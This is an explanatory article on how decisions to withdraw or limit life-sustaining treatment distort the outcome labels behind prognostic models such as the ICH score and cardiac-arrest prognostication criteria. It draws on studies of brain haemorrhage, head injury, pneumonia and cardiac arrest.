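# How treatment decisions distort the data behind clinical prognostic models

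## How a treatment decision becomes part of the outcome data

A prognostic model is a formula or trained AI system that uses a patient's present findings to estimate the chance of a future outcome, such as death in hospital, a heart attack within ten years or waking from a coma. Some models are point scores that a doctor can add up at the bedside, and others are neural networks that take in hundreds of measurements. Doctors often consult the estimate when they choose a treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposite ways of using it. Sometimes a bad forecast is a reason to treat more aggressively, as when doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. It can also be a reason to withhold a treatment that is burdensome or scarce.

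Developers build these models from the records of past patients, all of whom had doctors making decisions about their treatment. In intensive care, many deaths follow a treatment limitation, which is a decision to withhold, cap or withdraw treatment that might prolong life. The patient's record shows the death but not whether the patient would have died without the limitation, and collecting more records does not provide that information.

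### What a model learns from, and how researchers score it

Each training record pairs a patient's findings (age, pupil reactions, blood tests) with an outcome label, such as died or recovered, that the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, uses roughly one weight per finding. It multiplies each finding by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network has many more weights and can pick up combinations of findings, but it is trained to fit the same labels. For patients with identical findings, the best-fitting prediction is the share who had the outcome. If 30 out of 100 such patients died, that prediction is 30%, regardless of what they died of.

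Researchers then test the model on patients whose records they kept out of training, usually with two measures. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them go on to have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but the predictions are then about half the observed frequencies. Because both measures compare predictions with labels, neither can show that a label means something other than its name suggests.

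### How doctors and families decide to limit treatment

The most drastic limitation is withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST), which means stopping ventilation or other organ support and is usually followed by death. Withholding means not starting a treatment, such as dialysis or a breathing tube. At the Danish hospital Rigshospitalet, doctors withheld treatment from 7.2% of 694 patients in neurological intensive care and withdrew it from 17.9%, according to *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on uncertain prognosis, estimates that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow one of these decisions. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* reports that such decisions precede most intensive care deaths worldwide.

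A patient in a coma cannot take part in decisions about life-sustaining treatment, so the attending physician and a surrogate, usually a close relative, make them together. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of these decisions in adults with severe brain injuries. Doctors based their forecasts on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score for eye opening, speech and movement), whether the pupils reacted to light, brain scans and the overall severity of the injury. Older age made withdrawal more likely, and in one study it predicted early withdrawal better than the severity of the injury did. Doctors often expected the patient to survive with severe disability if treatment continued.

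Developers build prognostic models from largely the same findings that doctors use to decide on treatment. Doctors also base that decision on their own prognosis. *Burying our mistakes* cites studies that closely link limits on treatment to the doctor's estimate that survival is unlikely, for example under 10%.

*Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults* (Chapalain, Huet and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,684 patients with head injuries in 235 intensive care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2009 and 2024. Doctors made 52.3% of the decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment in the first three days. Over the 15 years, the share of patients with such a decision rose from 7.5% to 19.7%, and the share of hospital deaths that came after one rose from 30.7% to 57.8%. The rise in withdrawal decisions remained after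 adjustment for age and other measured prognostic factors. Even if the injuries had stayed the same, a model trained on the late years would learn from a larger share of deaths that came after a withdrawal decision than one trained on the early years.

Treatment decisions also depend on which doctor is on duty. In *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues (2020) presented 123 French intensive care doctors with the same eight chronically ill patients, each in two imagined emergencies, and asked ten questions about which treatments the doctors would use. The doctors' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After seeing the advance directives that the patients had drawn up following a long conversation about intensive care, the doctors chose to limit treatment more often, but they agreed no better (0.28). Smirdec and colleagues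 could not trace the doctors' choices to their age, religion, experience or type of hospital.

Those cases were simulated, but treatment decisions also vary in real practice. Among the studies that Abboud and colleagues reviewed, the rate of treatment withdrawal in European centres ranged from 0% in Eastern Europe to 96% in Northern Europe. In the United States, nonprofit hospitals withdrew treatment more often than for-profit ones, and in one study of brain haemorrhage the odds of withdrawal were 30% lower for Black patients and 60% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. What patients and families want may explain some of this variation, but is unlikely to explain all of it. *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians’ Decisions*, an interview study with 18 American nurses and doctors, starts from the premise that patients' preferences alone do not explain the differences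 between hospitals.

When doctors withdraw treatment, the recorded outcome doesn't show what continued treatment would have achieved. This is true even if withdrawal was the right decision, as it may well be when the case is hopeless or the patient asked for it.

### Observed risk and risk under continued treatment

In a group of patients with the same findings, x, let Y be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if doctors continue treatment and 0 if they withdraw it. Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each patient, Y₁ if doctors continue treatment and Y₀ if they withdraw it. Only one of these can occur, so the record shows Y₁ for patients whose treatment continued and Y₀ for those whose treatment was withdrawn, whose Y₁ is never known.

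Observed risk is how often an outcome occurred among similar patients under the treatment decisions actually made. Risk under continued treatment is how often it would occur if doctors continued treatment for all such patients. Statisticians use "risk" for good outcomes as well as bad. With recovery as the outcome, the observed risk is P(Y = 1 | x) and the risk under continued treatment is P(Y₁ = 1 | x).

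Every patient belongs either to the continued group or to the withdrawn group, so the observed figure is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(T = 1 | x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | T = 1, x) + P(T = 0 | x) × P(Y₀ = 1 | T = 0, x)

The observed recovery rate equals the share of patients whose treatment was continued times their recovery rate, plus the share whose treatment was withdrawn times their recovery rate after withdrawal. van Amsterdam and colleagues express the same idea as an average of potential outcomes over the treatment policy in force. If the policy changes, the observed risk changes too, even though the patients' illnesses are the same.

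Recovery after withdrawal is close to zero. *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules* reports that in 43 French intensive care units, 412 of 433 patients (95%) died in the unit after doctors withdrew treatment, half of them within about a day. After doctors withheld treatment, 172 of 344 (50%) died there. The near-zero recovery term therefore suits withdrawal, but a dataset that combines all treatment limitations needs a larger one.

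The risk under continued treatment has the same first term and a different second one:

P(Y₁ = 1 | x) = P(T = 1 | x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | T = 1, x) + P(T = 0 | x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | T = 0, x)

Subtract the first equation from the second and the continued patients cancel out. The remainder is the size of the distortion:

P(T = 0 | x) × [P(Y₁ = 1 | T = 0, x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | T = 0, x)]

This is the share of patients whose treatment was withdrawn, multiplied by how much continuing it would have changed their chance of recovery. It is zero if doctors withdrew treatment from nobody, or only from patients whom treatment could not have saved. Hospital records supply every quantity in these formulas except P(Y₁ = 1 | T = 0, x), the probability that patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have recovered if it had continued. Statistical methods can estimate this probability only under further conditions, chiefly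 that the data contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

### One hundred patients with the same findings

In an invented example, 100 patients arrive with identical findings. Doctors withdraw life support from 80, who all die, and continue treating the other 20, of whom 5 recover. The mixture formula gives 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.05, so a model trained on these records learns a 5% chance of recovery. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 5 of the 100 patients recovered, but the recovery rate among those whose treatment continued was 25%.

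If the doctors had continued treatment for everyone, the 5 recoveries would still have occurred. Anywhere from none to all of the 80 patients whose treatment was withdrawn could also have recovered.

| Of the 80 withdrawn, number who would have recovered | Recovery under continued treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 8 (one in ten) | 13% |
| 20 (one in four) | 25% |
| 80 | 85% |

More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The 25% figure is correct only if the 20 continued patients were representative of all 100. There is reason to doubt that they were, because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), doctors know the true outcome of the continued patients because somebody was optimistic enough to continue. If that optimism was based on something missing from the recorded findings, 25% is too high. If the decision depended mostly on the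 family's religion or the habits of the hospital, 25% could be about right. The model's 5% figure requires a stronger assumption, that none of the other 80 patients could have recovered. If even one in ten of them could have, the true figure is more than double what the model learned.

Each of the 80 deaths carries a contaminated label, an outcome label that a treatment decision helped to bring about, recorded as if the illness alone had caused it. Real datasets can contain a great many uncertain outcomes of this sort. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest and classed 1,429 of the outcomes, or 57%, as indeterminate. In most such datasets developers would simply count these patients as bad outcomes. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained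 that way largely learns when physicians limited care. (Their 1,429 also include patients in whom a second arrest or the failure of several organs intervened, so not every one reflects a doctor's choice.)

Suppose the hospital now adopts the model, and doctors withdraw life support whenever it predicts a recovery chance under 10%. The next hundred patients with these findings all get a prediction of 5%, so doctors withdraw life support from all of them, and all die. The recovery rate in the new data is 0%, and a model retrained on that data predicts 0%. Under the old practice, 20 patients in every hundred provided some evidence about recovery with continued treatment. The new data include no such patients, so based on that data alone, the recovery rate with continued treatment could be anything from 0% to 100%.

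This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that leads to actions that make it come true. The AUC would not reveal it. Suppose each dataset also includes 100 milder cases, all treated. The original model gives each of these patients a 60% chance of recovery, and 60 recover. Across all 200 patients, the model's AUC rises from 0.81 before the new rule to 0.86 after it, with ties counted as half.

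### Pneumonia and asthma: when treatment hides a danger

Treatment can also distort the labels in the other direction when it works. The classic case comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The eight models performed almost equally well. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

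All 14,199 patients had been treated in hospital, however, and the decision was whether to treat patients at home instead. Cooper and colleagues stated that they therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They would have preferred data from a trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random, but such a trial would have been unethical. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already acknowledged the same limitation in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), for which they trained a rule-learning program on these records. They labelled the program's two predictions "low risk" and "high risk" because data on inpatients alone could not show who was fit for outpatient care.

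*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning program that concluded that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Their death rate really was below average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was good enough to lower it. None of the 46 findings in the dataset recorded admission to intensive care, so a model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the treatment it prompted. The project needed to know how these patients would fare without intensive treatment, but the records showed how they fared with it. If doctors had sent them home because of their low death rate, the patients would have missed the intensive care that had kept it low.

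The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find its weight in that model and change the sign. They worried that the neural networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the 14,199 records with a type of model that displays the effect of each finding as a separate graph. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, and its graphs showed the asthma effect again. They also showed two effects that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these effects too,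 but left that for further investigation.

One repair is to edit the graph by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes doing this to a later pneumonia model with the same asthma effect. The correction was deliberately conservative, since one could argue for going further and having asthma raise the predicted risk. The size of the corrected effect cannot be determined from the data, and somebody has to notice the problem before it can be corrected. Doctors noticed this one because they knew that asthma is dangerous. They would have no similar reason to notice the effect of treatment limitation, which makes patients who already look gravely ill appear even more certain to die. In the 2015 model, the graph for age has a jump in risk at about 86 that a reader would probably overlook. Caruana and colleagues thought the jump might be an artefact of the model, but they also considered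 that doctors, knowingly or not, may treat patients over 85 differently, and that more of them die as a result.

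## Brain haemorrhage and head injury: scores built on patients whose care was limited

Specialists in brain haemorrhage found this problem in a point score, a much simpler model than a neural network. The score predicts death after intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding into the brain tissue.

### The ICH score

*The ICH score* (2001), by the neurologist J. Claude Hemphill and four co-authors, drew on the records of all patients with acute ICH who came to the University of California, San Francisco in 1997 and 1998. ICH made up 10% to 15% of strokes, and doctors had no treatment of proven benefit. Using logistic regression, the team found five factors that independently predicted death within 30 days, and turned them into points:

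| Finding on arrival | Points |
|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale 3–4 (deepest coma) | 2 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale 5–12 | 1 |
| Age 80 or over | 1 |
| Bleeding that began in the lower part of the brain (brainstem or cerebellum) | 1 |
| At least 30 cm³ of blood | 1 |
| Blood in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers | 1 |

All 26 patients who scored 0 survived, and all 6 who scored 5 died. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) gives 30-day mortality as 13% for a score of 1, 26% for 2, 72% for 3 and 97% for 4. An 82-year-old with a coma score of 8, 40 cm³ of blood in one hemisphere and some in the ventricles scores 4, which means a predicted 97% chance of death within 30 days. At 79, the same patient would score 3 and have a predicted 72% chance.

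Morgenstern and colleagues point out that neither the ICH score nor the other common models for brain haemorrhage accounted for early decisions to limit treatment. If doctors in San Francisco stopped treating some of the patients with 4 points, the 97% death rate for that score includes those patients' deaths.

### Becker's 87 patients

The ICH score came out in April 2001. The month before, Becker and colleagues (2001) had warned against this kind of modelling in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*. They followed 87 consecutive patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. When the researchers added withdrawal of support to their model of outcome, every other variable lost its predictive value.

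That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the other variables could have lost their value in the same way even if all 23 patients whose support was withdrawn had been beyond saving. According to Becker and colleagues, withdrawing support from such patients invariably leads to death, so only 7 deaths remained among the other 64 patients. That is too few for a model to estimate reliably how age or the volume of blood relates to death.

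The study's better evidence concerns doctors' forecasts. Becker and colleagues showed case histories, without the outcomes, to members of the neurology and neurosurgery departments. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, the clinicians generally saw no hope of a good outcome, although patients with severe haemorrhages had done better than expected when treated without early limits on care. Of the 27 patients with a coma score of 8 or less and more than 60 cm³ of blood, 9 survived. Cases like these show that a hopeless forecast can be wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

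### Do-not-resuscitate orders and the hospitals that write them

A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops, and formally limits no other treatment. Doctors write these orders for the sickest patients, so the higher death rate among patients who have them is weak evidence that the orders themselves contribute to deaths. Comparing hospitals is more informative, because a patient's prognosis has less influence on which hospital they are taken to than on whether they receive a DNR order.

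In *Hospital usage of early do-not-resuscitate orders and outcome after intracerebral hemorrhage*, Hemphill, Newman and colleagues (2004) compared early DNR use and deaths among 8,233 patients in 234 Californian hospitals. The share of patients with a DNR order in the first 24 hours ranged from 0% to 70% across hospitals. If one hospital used the orders 10% more often than another with a similar mix of patients, its patients had 13% higher odds of dying there. For a patient with a 40% risk of death, 13% higher odds mean a risk of about 43%.

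Hemphill discussed this result in a commentary, *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect* (2007). He took a hospital's rate of DNR orders as a marker of how aggressively it treated patients in general, because the hospitals that wrote the most early orders also put fewer patients on ventilators, operated on fewer, and had shorter stays and lower costs. He did not think that one patient's order was causing another patient's death. He also doubted that doctors at these hospitals were much better at predicting, within a day, who would end up severely disabled.

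The adjustment has a weakness, however, because the database had no direct measure of coma and the researchers used mechanical ventilation instead. If a hospital seldom ventilates comatose patients, their illness looks milder in the data than it is, and the hospital's death rate looks worse than it should.

In *Early Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2021), Madhok and colleagues repeated the analysis on 9,958 Californian patients from 2013 and 2014. They still found an association, with the likelihood of death in hospital rising by 26% for every 10% increase in a hospital's use of early orders. But relative risks were now similar in high-use and low-use hospitals, both for patients with an order and for those without, so the orders may no longer be a marker of less aggressive care. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate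 orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival at one English hospital improved markedly after it introduced a standard package of early treatment, and that a fall in early DNR orders mediated the improvement.

The effect on prediction models is easiest to see in *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2010). The study compared three models' predictions with the actual 30-day mortality of 487 patients, 35% of whom had early DNR orders.

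| Patients | Actual mortality | ICH score | Cincinnati model | ICH grading scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.7% | 39.9% | 40.4% | 53.9% |
| With early DNR order | 83.5% | 64.8% | 57.2% | 77.8% |
| Without early DNR order | 20.8% | 26.6% | 31.4% | 41.1% |

Across all patients, the mortality predicted by the ICH score was less than three percentage points off, so a hospital that checked only the total might well have been satisfied. But the prediction was 19 percentage points too low for patients with an early order and 6 percentage points too high for the rest. These errors nearly cancel in the overall figure because it averages the two groups, as in the mixture formula. The table does not show how the orders themselves affected mortality. Doctors may have written them for patients who were sicker than their ICH scores suggested, and some of the 83.5% who died would have died under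 any treatment.

### Five days of full support

Morgenstern and colleagues observed patients whose doctors had agreed not to limit treatment early. Between 2009 and 2013 they enrolled 109 patients at five American hospitals. All had a coma score of 12 or less, and none had a DNR order or withdrawal of treatment planned for the first five days. The researchers assigned no treatment and only encouraged doctors to follow the guidelines.

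Expected mortality was the average of the rates that the ICH score assigns to the patients' point totals. Thirteen patients had 1 point, 43 had 2, 39 had 3, 13 had 4 and one had 5, which gives about 55 expected deaths, or 50%. Within 30 days, 22 patients had died, or 20.2%. Observed mortality was 29.8 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 21.5 to 37.7).

Some patients survived with severe disability. After 90 days, 27.1% had died, 21.5% were bedridden and needed help with everything, 21.5% had moderately severe disability, and 29.9% could at least walk without another person's help. This last group doubled from 16 patients at day 30 to 32 at day 90. Two of the 32 had arrived with 4 points and a predicted 97% chance of death.

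The study had no control group of similar patients from the same years whose doctors made decisions in the usual way. Its comparison group was in effect the San Francisco patients of 1997 and 1998. Intensive care had improved since then, and Morgenstern and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

Selection could account for another part. Of 417 patients who met the coma criterion and had no earlier DNR order, 148 received one before day five and so were not enrolled. They were older than the enrolled patients (73 against 62 years) and in deeper coma. The ICH score corrects for those differences, at least roughly, but not for anything else that led doctors or families to choose a DNR order. If all 148 had received full support, mortality among them and the 109 enrolled patients together could have been anywhere from 9%, if all 148 had survived, to 66%, if all had died.

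The earlier figures from Zahuranec and colleagues also suggest that it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 30-point gap to continued treatment. Among their patients without early DNR orders, the score was only 6 points too high. The two gaps need not match, because their patients were less ill on average and five days of committed treatment is more than the absence of a DNR order. The 20.2% figure is also not quite the risk under continued treatment, because doctors moved 17 of the 109 patients to comfort care later in their stay.

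The study does show that the score's percentages were badly wrong for patients like these under this kind of care. To find out why, researchers would need a trial. It would be unethical to randomly assign patients to withdrawal of treatment, but Morgenstern and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of an intervention to change doctors' behaviour.

Another response is to build the model only from patients who received full treatment, as the max-ICH score does. Its developers followed more than 500 such patients, of whom 30% died in the long term and 45% had a favourable level of function after a year. In fully treated patients, it later predicted function better than the ICH score did. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Massad, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of stroke patients in Florida, cites these findings. Such a score avoids outcome data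 distorted by limits on treatment, but its predictions apply to patients whose treatment was limited only if they resemble the fully treated patients.

### Florida: half of the highest scorers within 48 hours

Since 2010, American guidelines have advised against new DNR orders or withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment before the second full day in hospital. Massad and colleagues examined what doctors did in practice, using data on 12,426 patients in the Florida Stroke Registry from 2013 to 2022.

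| ICH score | Patients | WLST | WLST within 48 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,630 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 3–4 | 3,214 | 58.3% | 24.2% | 39.1% |
| 5–6 | 581 | 72.8% | 50.8% | 66.3% |

Of the 2,129 patients who died in hospital, 73.1% had a recorded withdrawal decision. The ICH score was the strongest predictor of that decision, ahead of age, region of Florida, consciousness on arrival, insurance and race. The association between score and withdrawal hardly changed from 2015–2018 to 2019–2022.

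In the highest group, more patients had treatment withdrawn than died in hospital. Across the registry, doctors recorded withdrawal for 3,393 patients, but only 1,556 of them died before discharge. The registry counts a move to comfort care as withdrawal, and many of the other 1,837 patients presumably went home or to a hospice to die. Because the registry does not follow patients after discharge, a model trained on death in hospital would count all 1,837 as survivors, so here the treatment decision distorts the label in the opposite direction.

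*Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes Massad as saying that the score "does not simply predict the outcome but helps determine it". Her data are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if no doctor had ever calculated the score, because it is built from factors that would worry any neurologist, such as coma, age and a large bleed. The registry also lacked consistent information on advance directives and had none on what families wanted, and only 20% of its ICH patients had a recorded score. Massad and colleagues claim only an association. To test for a cause, they propose that hospitals switch to a protocol of delayed decisions one after another, in random order, with those yet to switch serving as concurrent controls.

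### Head injury: matching the dead with the living

Treatment limitation is at least as common after severe traumatic brain injury. In *Treatment-limiting decisions in patients with severe traumatic brain injury in the Netherlands*, such a decision preceded 95.9% of deaths, and the median time from admission to the decision was two days. Where the patient is treated also matters. Kusterbeck describes a machine-learning model, based on 155,639 American patients, that predicts withdrawal of treatment. Its three most important predictors were age, the coma score and the hospital's own withdrawal rate.

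In *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2024), Sanders and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened to patients who died after treatment was withdrawn if it had continued. They used data from TRACK-TBI, a study that follows head injury patients at American trauma centres. The data covered 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 centres over seven and a half years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024).

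The researchers first used each patient's demographic and clinical characteristics to estimate a propensity score, the probability that doctors would withdraw treatment. They then matched patients who had died after withdrawal with patients who had similar scores but whose treatment had continued. If two patients were equally likely to have treatment withdrawn, and only chance or local habit decided which of them did, the outcome of the patient whose treatment continued is a fair guide to what the other could have expected. Researchers have used the same approach to study patients after cardiac arrest.

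Ninety patients had died after withdrawal of life support, at a median of 5.4 days after the injury, and Sanders and colleagues found matches for 80 of them. Matching fails when doctors withdraw treatment from every patient of a certain type, because there are no similar patients who continued treatment to compare them with. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, meaning that every type of patient must have some chance of receiving the treatment, here continued life support.

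Six months after the injury, the researchers had outcomes for 56 of the matched patients whose treatment had continued. Of these, 31 (55%) had died. More than 30% of the 25 survivors had regained at least partial independence, which means at least 8 people, or about one in seven of the 56.

Outcomes also varied with how likely withdrawal had been. Sanders and colleagues divided the patients whose treatment continued into three tiers by their estimated probability of withdrawal: up to 11%, 11% to 27%, and 27% to 70%. In the two lower tiers, about half or more of the survivors were at least partly independent by six months. In the highest tier none were, although two people had become independent, with some remaining limitations, by twelve months. The doctors' pessimism therefore had some basis, since death or severe disability was the usual result among the patients for whom they were most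 inclined to withdraw treatment.

These estimates could be too optimistic, because patients were matched only on what the researchers measured. If a doctor withdrew treatment because a patient failed to respond in some way that nobody recorded, the matched survivor was not comparable. The top tier is also wide, and a patient with a 30% chance of withdrawal may be a poor match for one with a 70% chance. With 56 patients across three tiers, a few patients can shift any of the percentages.

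Follow-up may also have ended too early. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a newer matched analysis by Shawn Eagle and colleagues, who followed patients in Pittsburgh for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent three months after the injury were at least partly independent by two years. Eagle says that patients who recover well often don't start to follow commands until close to two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw treatment within three days. His patients came from the Pittsburgh arm of TRACK-TBI, so the analysis uses some of the same data with longer follow-up and is not an independent confirmation.

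### The same deaths in clinical trials

Contaminated labels can also distort the results of trials of new treatments. Suppose a drug raises the share of good recoveries from 50% to 60%, but doctors in both groups withdraw life-sustaining treatment from one in five of the patients who would have recovered. The trial would then record good recoveries in 40% and 48% of patients, a benefit of 8 points instead of 10. Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, simulated many such trials, assuming that doctors had misjudged between 2% and 20% of cases. These errors reversed the statistical conclusion in a median of 22.1% of trials. When doctors knew who was receiving the new treatment and kept those patients on life support more often, a modest benefit could look larger than it was.

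The 2% to 20% figure is an assumption, and published trials seldom include the data needed to check it. Taran and colleagues reviewed 69 trials in acute brain injury from 2015 to 2024 and found that only 17 reported how often doctors withdrew treatment. These included 2 of the 9 head injury trials and 2 of the 7 brain haemorrhage trials. A developer who trains a prognostic model on data from the other trials may be unable to tell which deaths followed a decision to withdraw treatment.

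## Cardiac arrest: what might have happened without withdrawal

Sanders and colleagues had to find their comparison patients in hospitals where doctors were withdrawing treatment from similar people. Researchers who study cardiac arrest can also use records from South Korea and some communities in Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdraw life support from comatose patients. Those records show how such patients fare when treatment continues.

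### Coma and the European criteria

When the heart stops, the brain loses its oxygen and soon runs out of energy. Resuscitation can restart the heart, but the returning blood sets off further damage, including inflammation and swelling, over the next hours and days. About 80% of resuscitated patients are in a coma when they reach intensive care, and nearly half of the survivors are still unconscious after 72 hours (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026, *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*). Brain injury accounts for about two-thirds of deaths among the unconscious patients, usually because doctors withdraw life support when they expect a poor recovery.

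Researchers often grade recovery on a five-point scale, the Cerebral Performance Category (CPC). Categories 1 and 2 cover people who can look after themselves, 3 is severe disability in a conscious person, 4 is a persistent vegetative state and 5 is death. Most recent studies count only 1 and 2 as good outcomes, but some include 3.

European doctors follow guidelines that the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) publishes jointly with the European Resuscitation Council (ERC). In the current version, Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before they make a prognosis. If the patient still does not obey commands, and sedatives or other temporary causes do not explain it, a poor outcome is likely when at least two of these six findings are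 present:

| Finding | Meaning | Time after the heart restarts |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | Pupils ignore light and the eyes do not blink when touched | 72 hours or later |
| No N20 response on either side | Stimulating a nerve in the arm produces no signal in the brain's cortex | 24 hours or later |
| Highly malignant EEG | The brain's electrical activity is flat, or flat with intermittent bursts | After 24 hours |
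| Neuron-specific enolase (NSE) above 60 µg/L | High blood level of a marker of nerve cell damage | 48 hours, 72 hours or both |
| Status myoclonus | Continuous jerking of the whole body for 30 minutes or more | Within 72 hours |
| Widespread injury on a CT or MRI scan | Visible damage from lack of oxygen | No fixed time |

The 2021 version used the same six findings but applied them to a narrower group. According to *Changes to the European Resuscitation Council guidelines for adult resuscitation*, patients had to have a motor score of 3 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, meaning that, at best, they bent their limbs abnormally in response to pain.

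Doctors have reason to wait because sedatives can suppress reflexes and brain activity, and the brain may need time to recover from the loss of oxygen. Many patients who lack pupil reflexes in the first hours go on to do well, and Nolan and colleagues report that absent reflexes become a fully reliable sign of a poor outcome only after about 96 hours.

Doctors need two findings because any single one can mislead. Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings*, studied 127 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day. A 67-year-old woman with a flat EEG had a favourable outcome, and one patient with an NSE level above 90 µg/L left intensive care in the best category, CPC 1. None of the 18 patients without an N20 response did well, but *Cerebral hypoxia, missing cortical somatosensory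 evoked potentials and recovery of consciousness* describes an exception, a 25-year-old architect.

In this field, a false positive is a patient who would recover well but whose tests predict a poor outcome. The false positive rate is the share of patients with good outcomes who were predicted to have poor ones. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* measured this rate in 660 Korean patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day. Of these, 108 had a good outcome at six months, and the European algorithm had predicted a poor outcome for none of them. It identified 58% of the patients with poor outcomes and classed the rest as indeterminate.

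Zero errors among 108 people is reassuring, but the confidence interval for the false positive rate still extends to 3.4%. Nolan and colleagues cite a survey of 640 healthcare providers, about half of whom would accept a rate of no more than 0.1% for withdrawing treatment. When a test makes no errors in n patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so meeting that standard would require around 3,000 good recoveries without an error.

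Doctors can give a poor prognosis without deciding to withdraw treatment. Nolan and colleagues advise them to discuss the prognosis separately from withdrawing treatment, and to consider age, other illnesses and the patient's wishes before withdrawing it.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. With continued treatment, he would still have done badly if the prognosis was right, but might have recovered if it was wrong. In both cases, the record shows a poor prognosis followed by a poor outcome.

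When doctors give a good prognosis, they continue treatment, so if the patient then does badly, everyone can tell that the prognosis was wrong. Mertens and colleagues call this an error signal. Withdrawing treatment after a poor prognosis removes this signal, because nobody can then tell whether the prognosis was correct.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 comatose patients would recover well with continued treatment, and a test wrongly gives 10 of them a poor prognosis. Its true false positive rate is 5%. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with a poor result, those 10 patients die and the hospital records 190 good recoveries, all in patients with favourable results. The measured false positive rate is then 0%, as it would be if the test had been wrong about 100 of the 200.

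Mertens and colleagues describe how such errors affect research on new tests. If researchers evaluate a new test while doctors still base their decisions on the old one, any patient who died because of an error in the old test counts as a poor outcome. In the invented example, a better test that correctly gave the 10 patients a good prognosis would appear to have made 10 mistakes. Established tests do make errors, and Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the N20 test.

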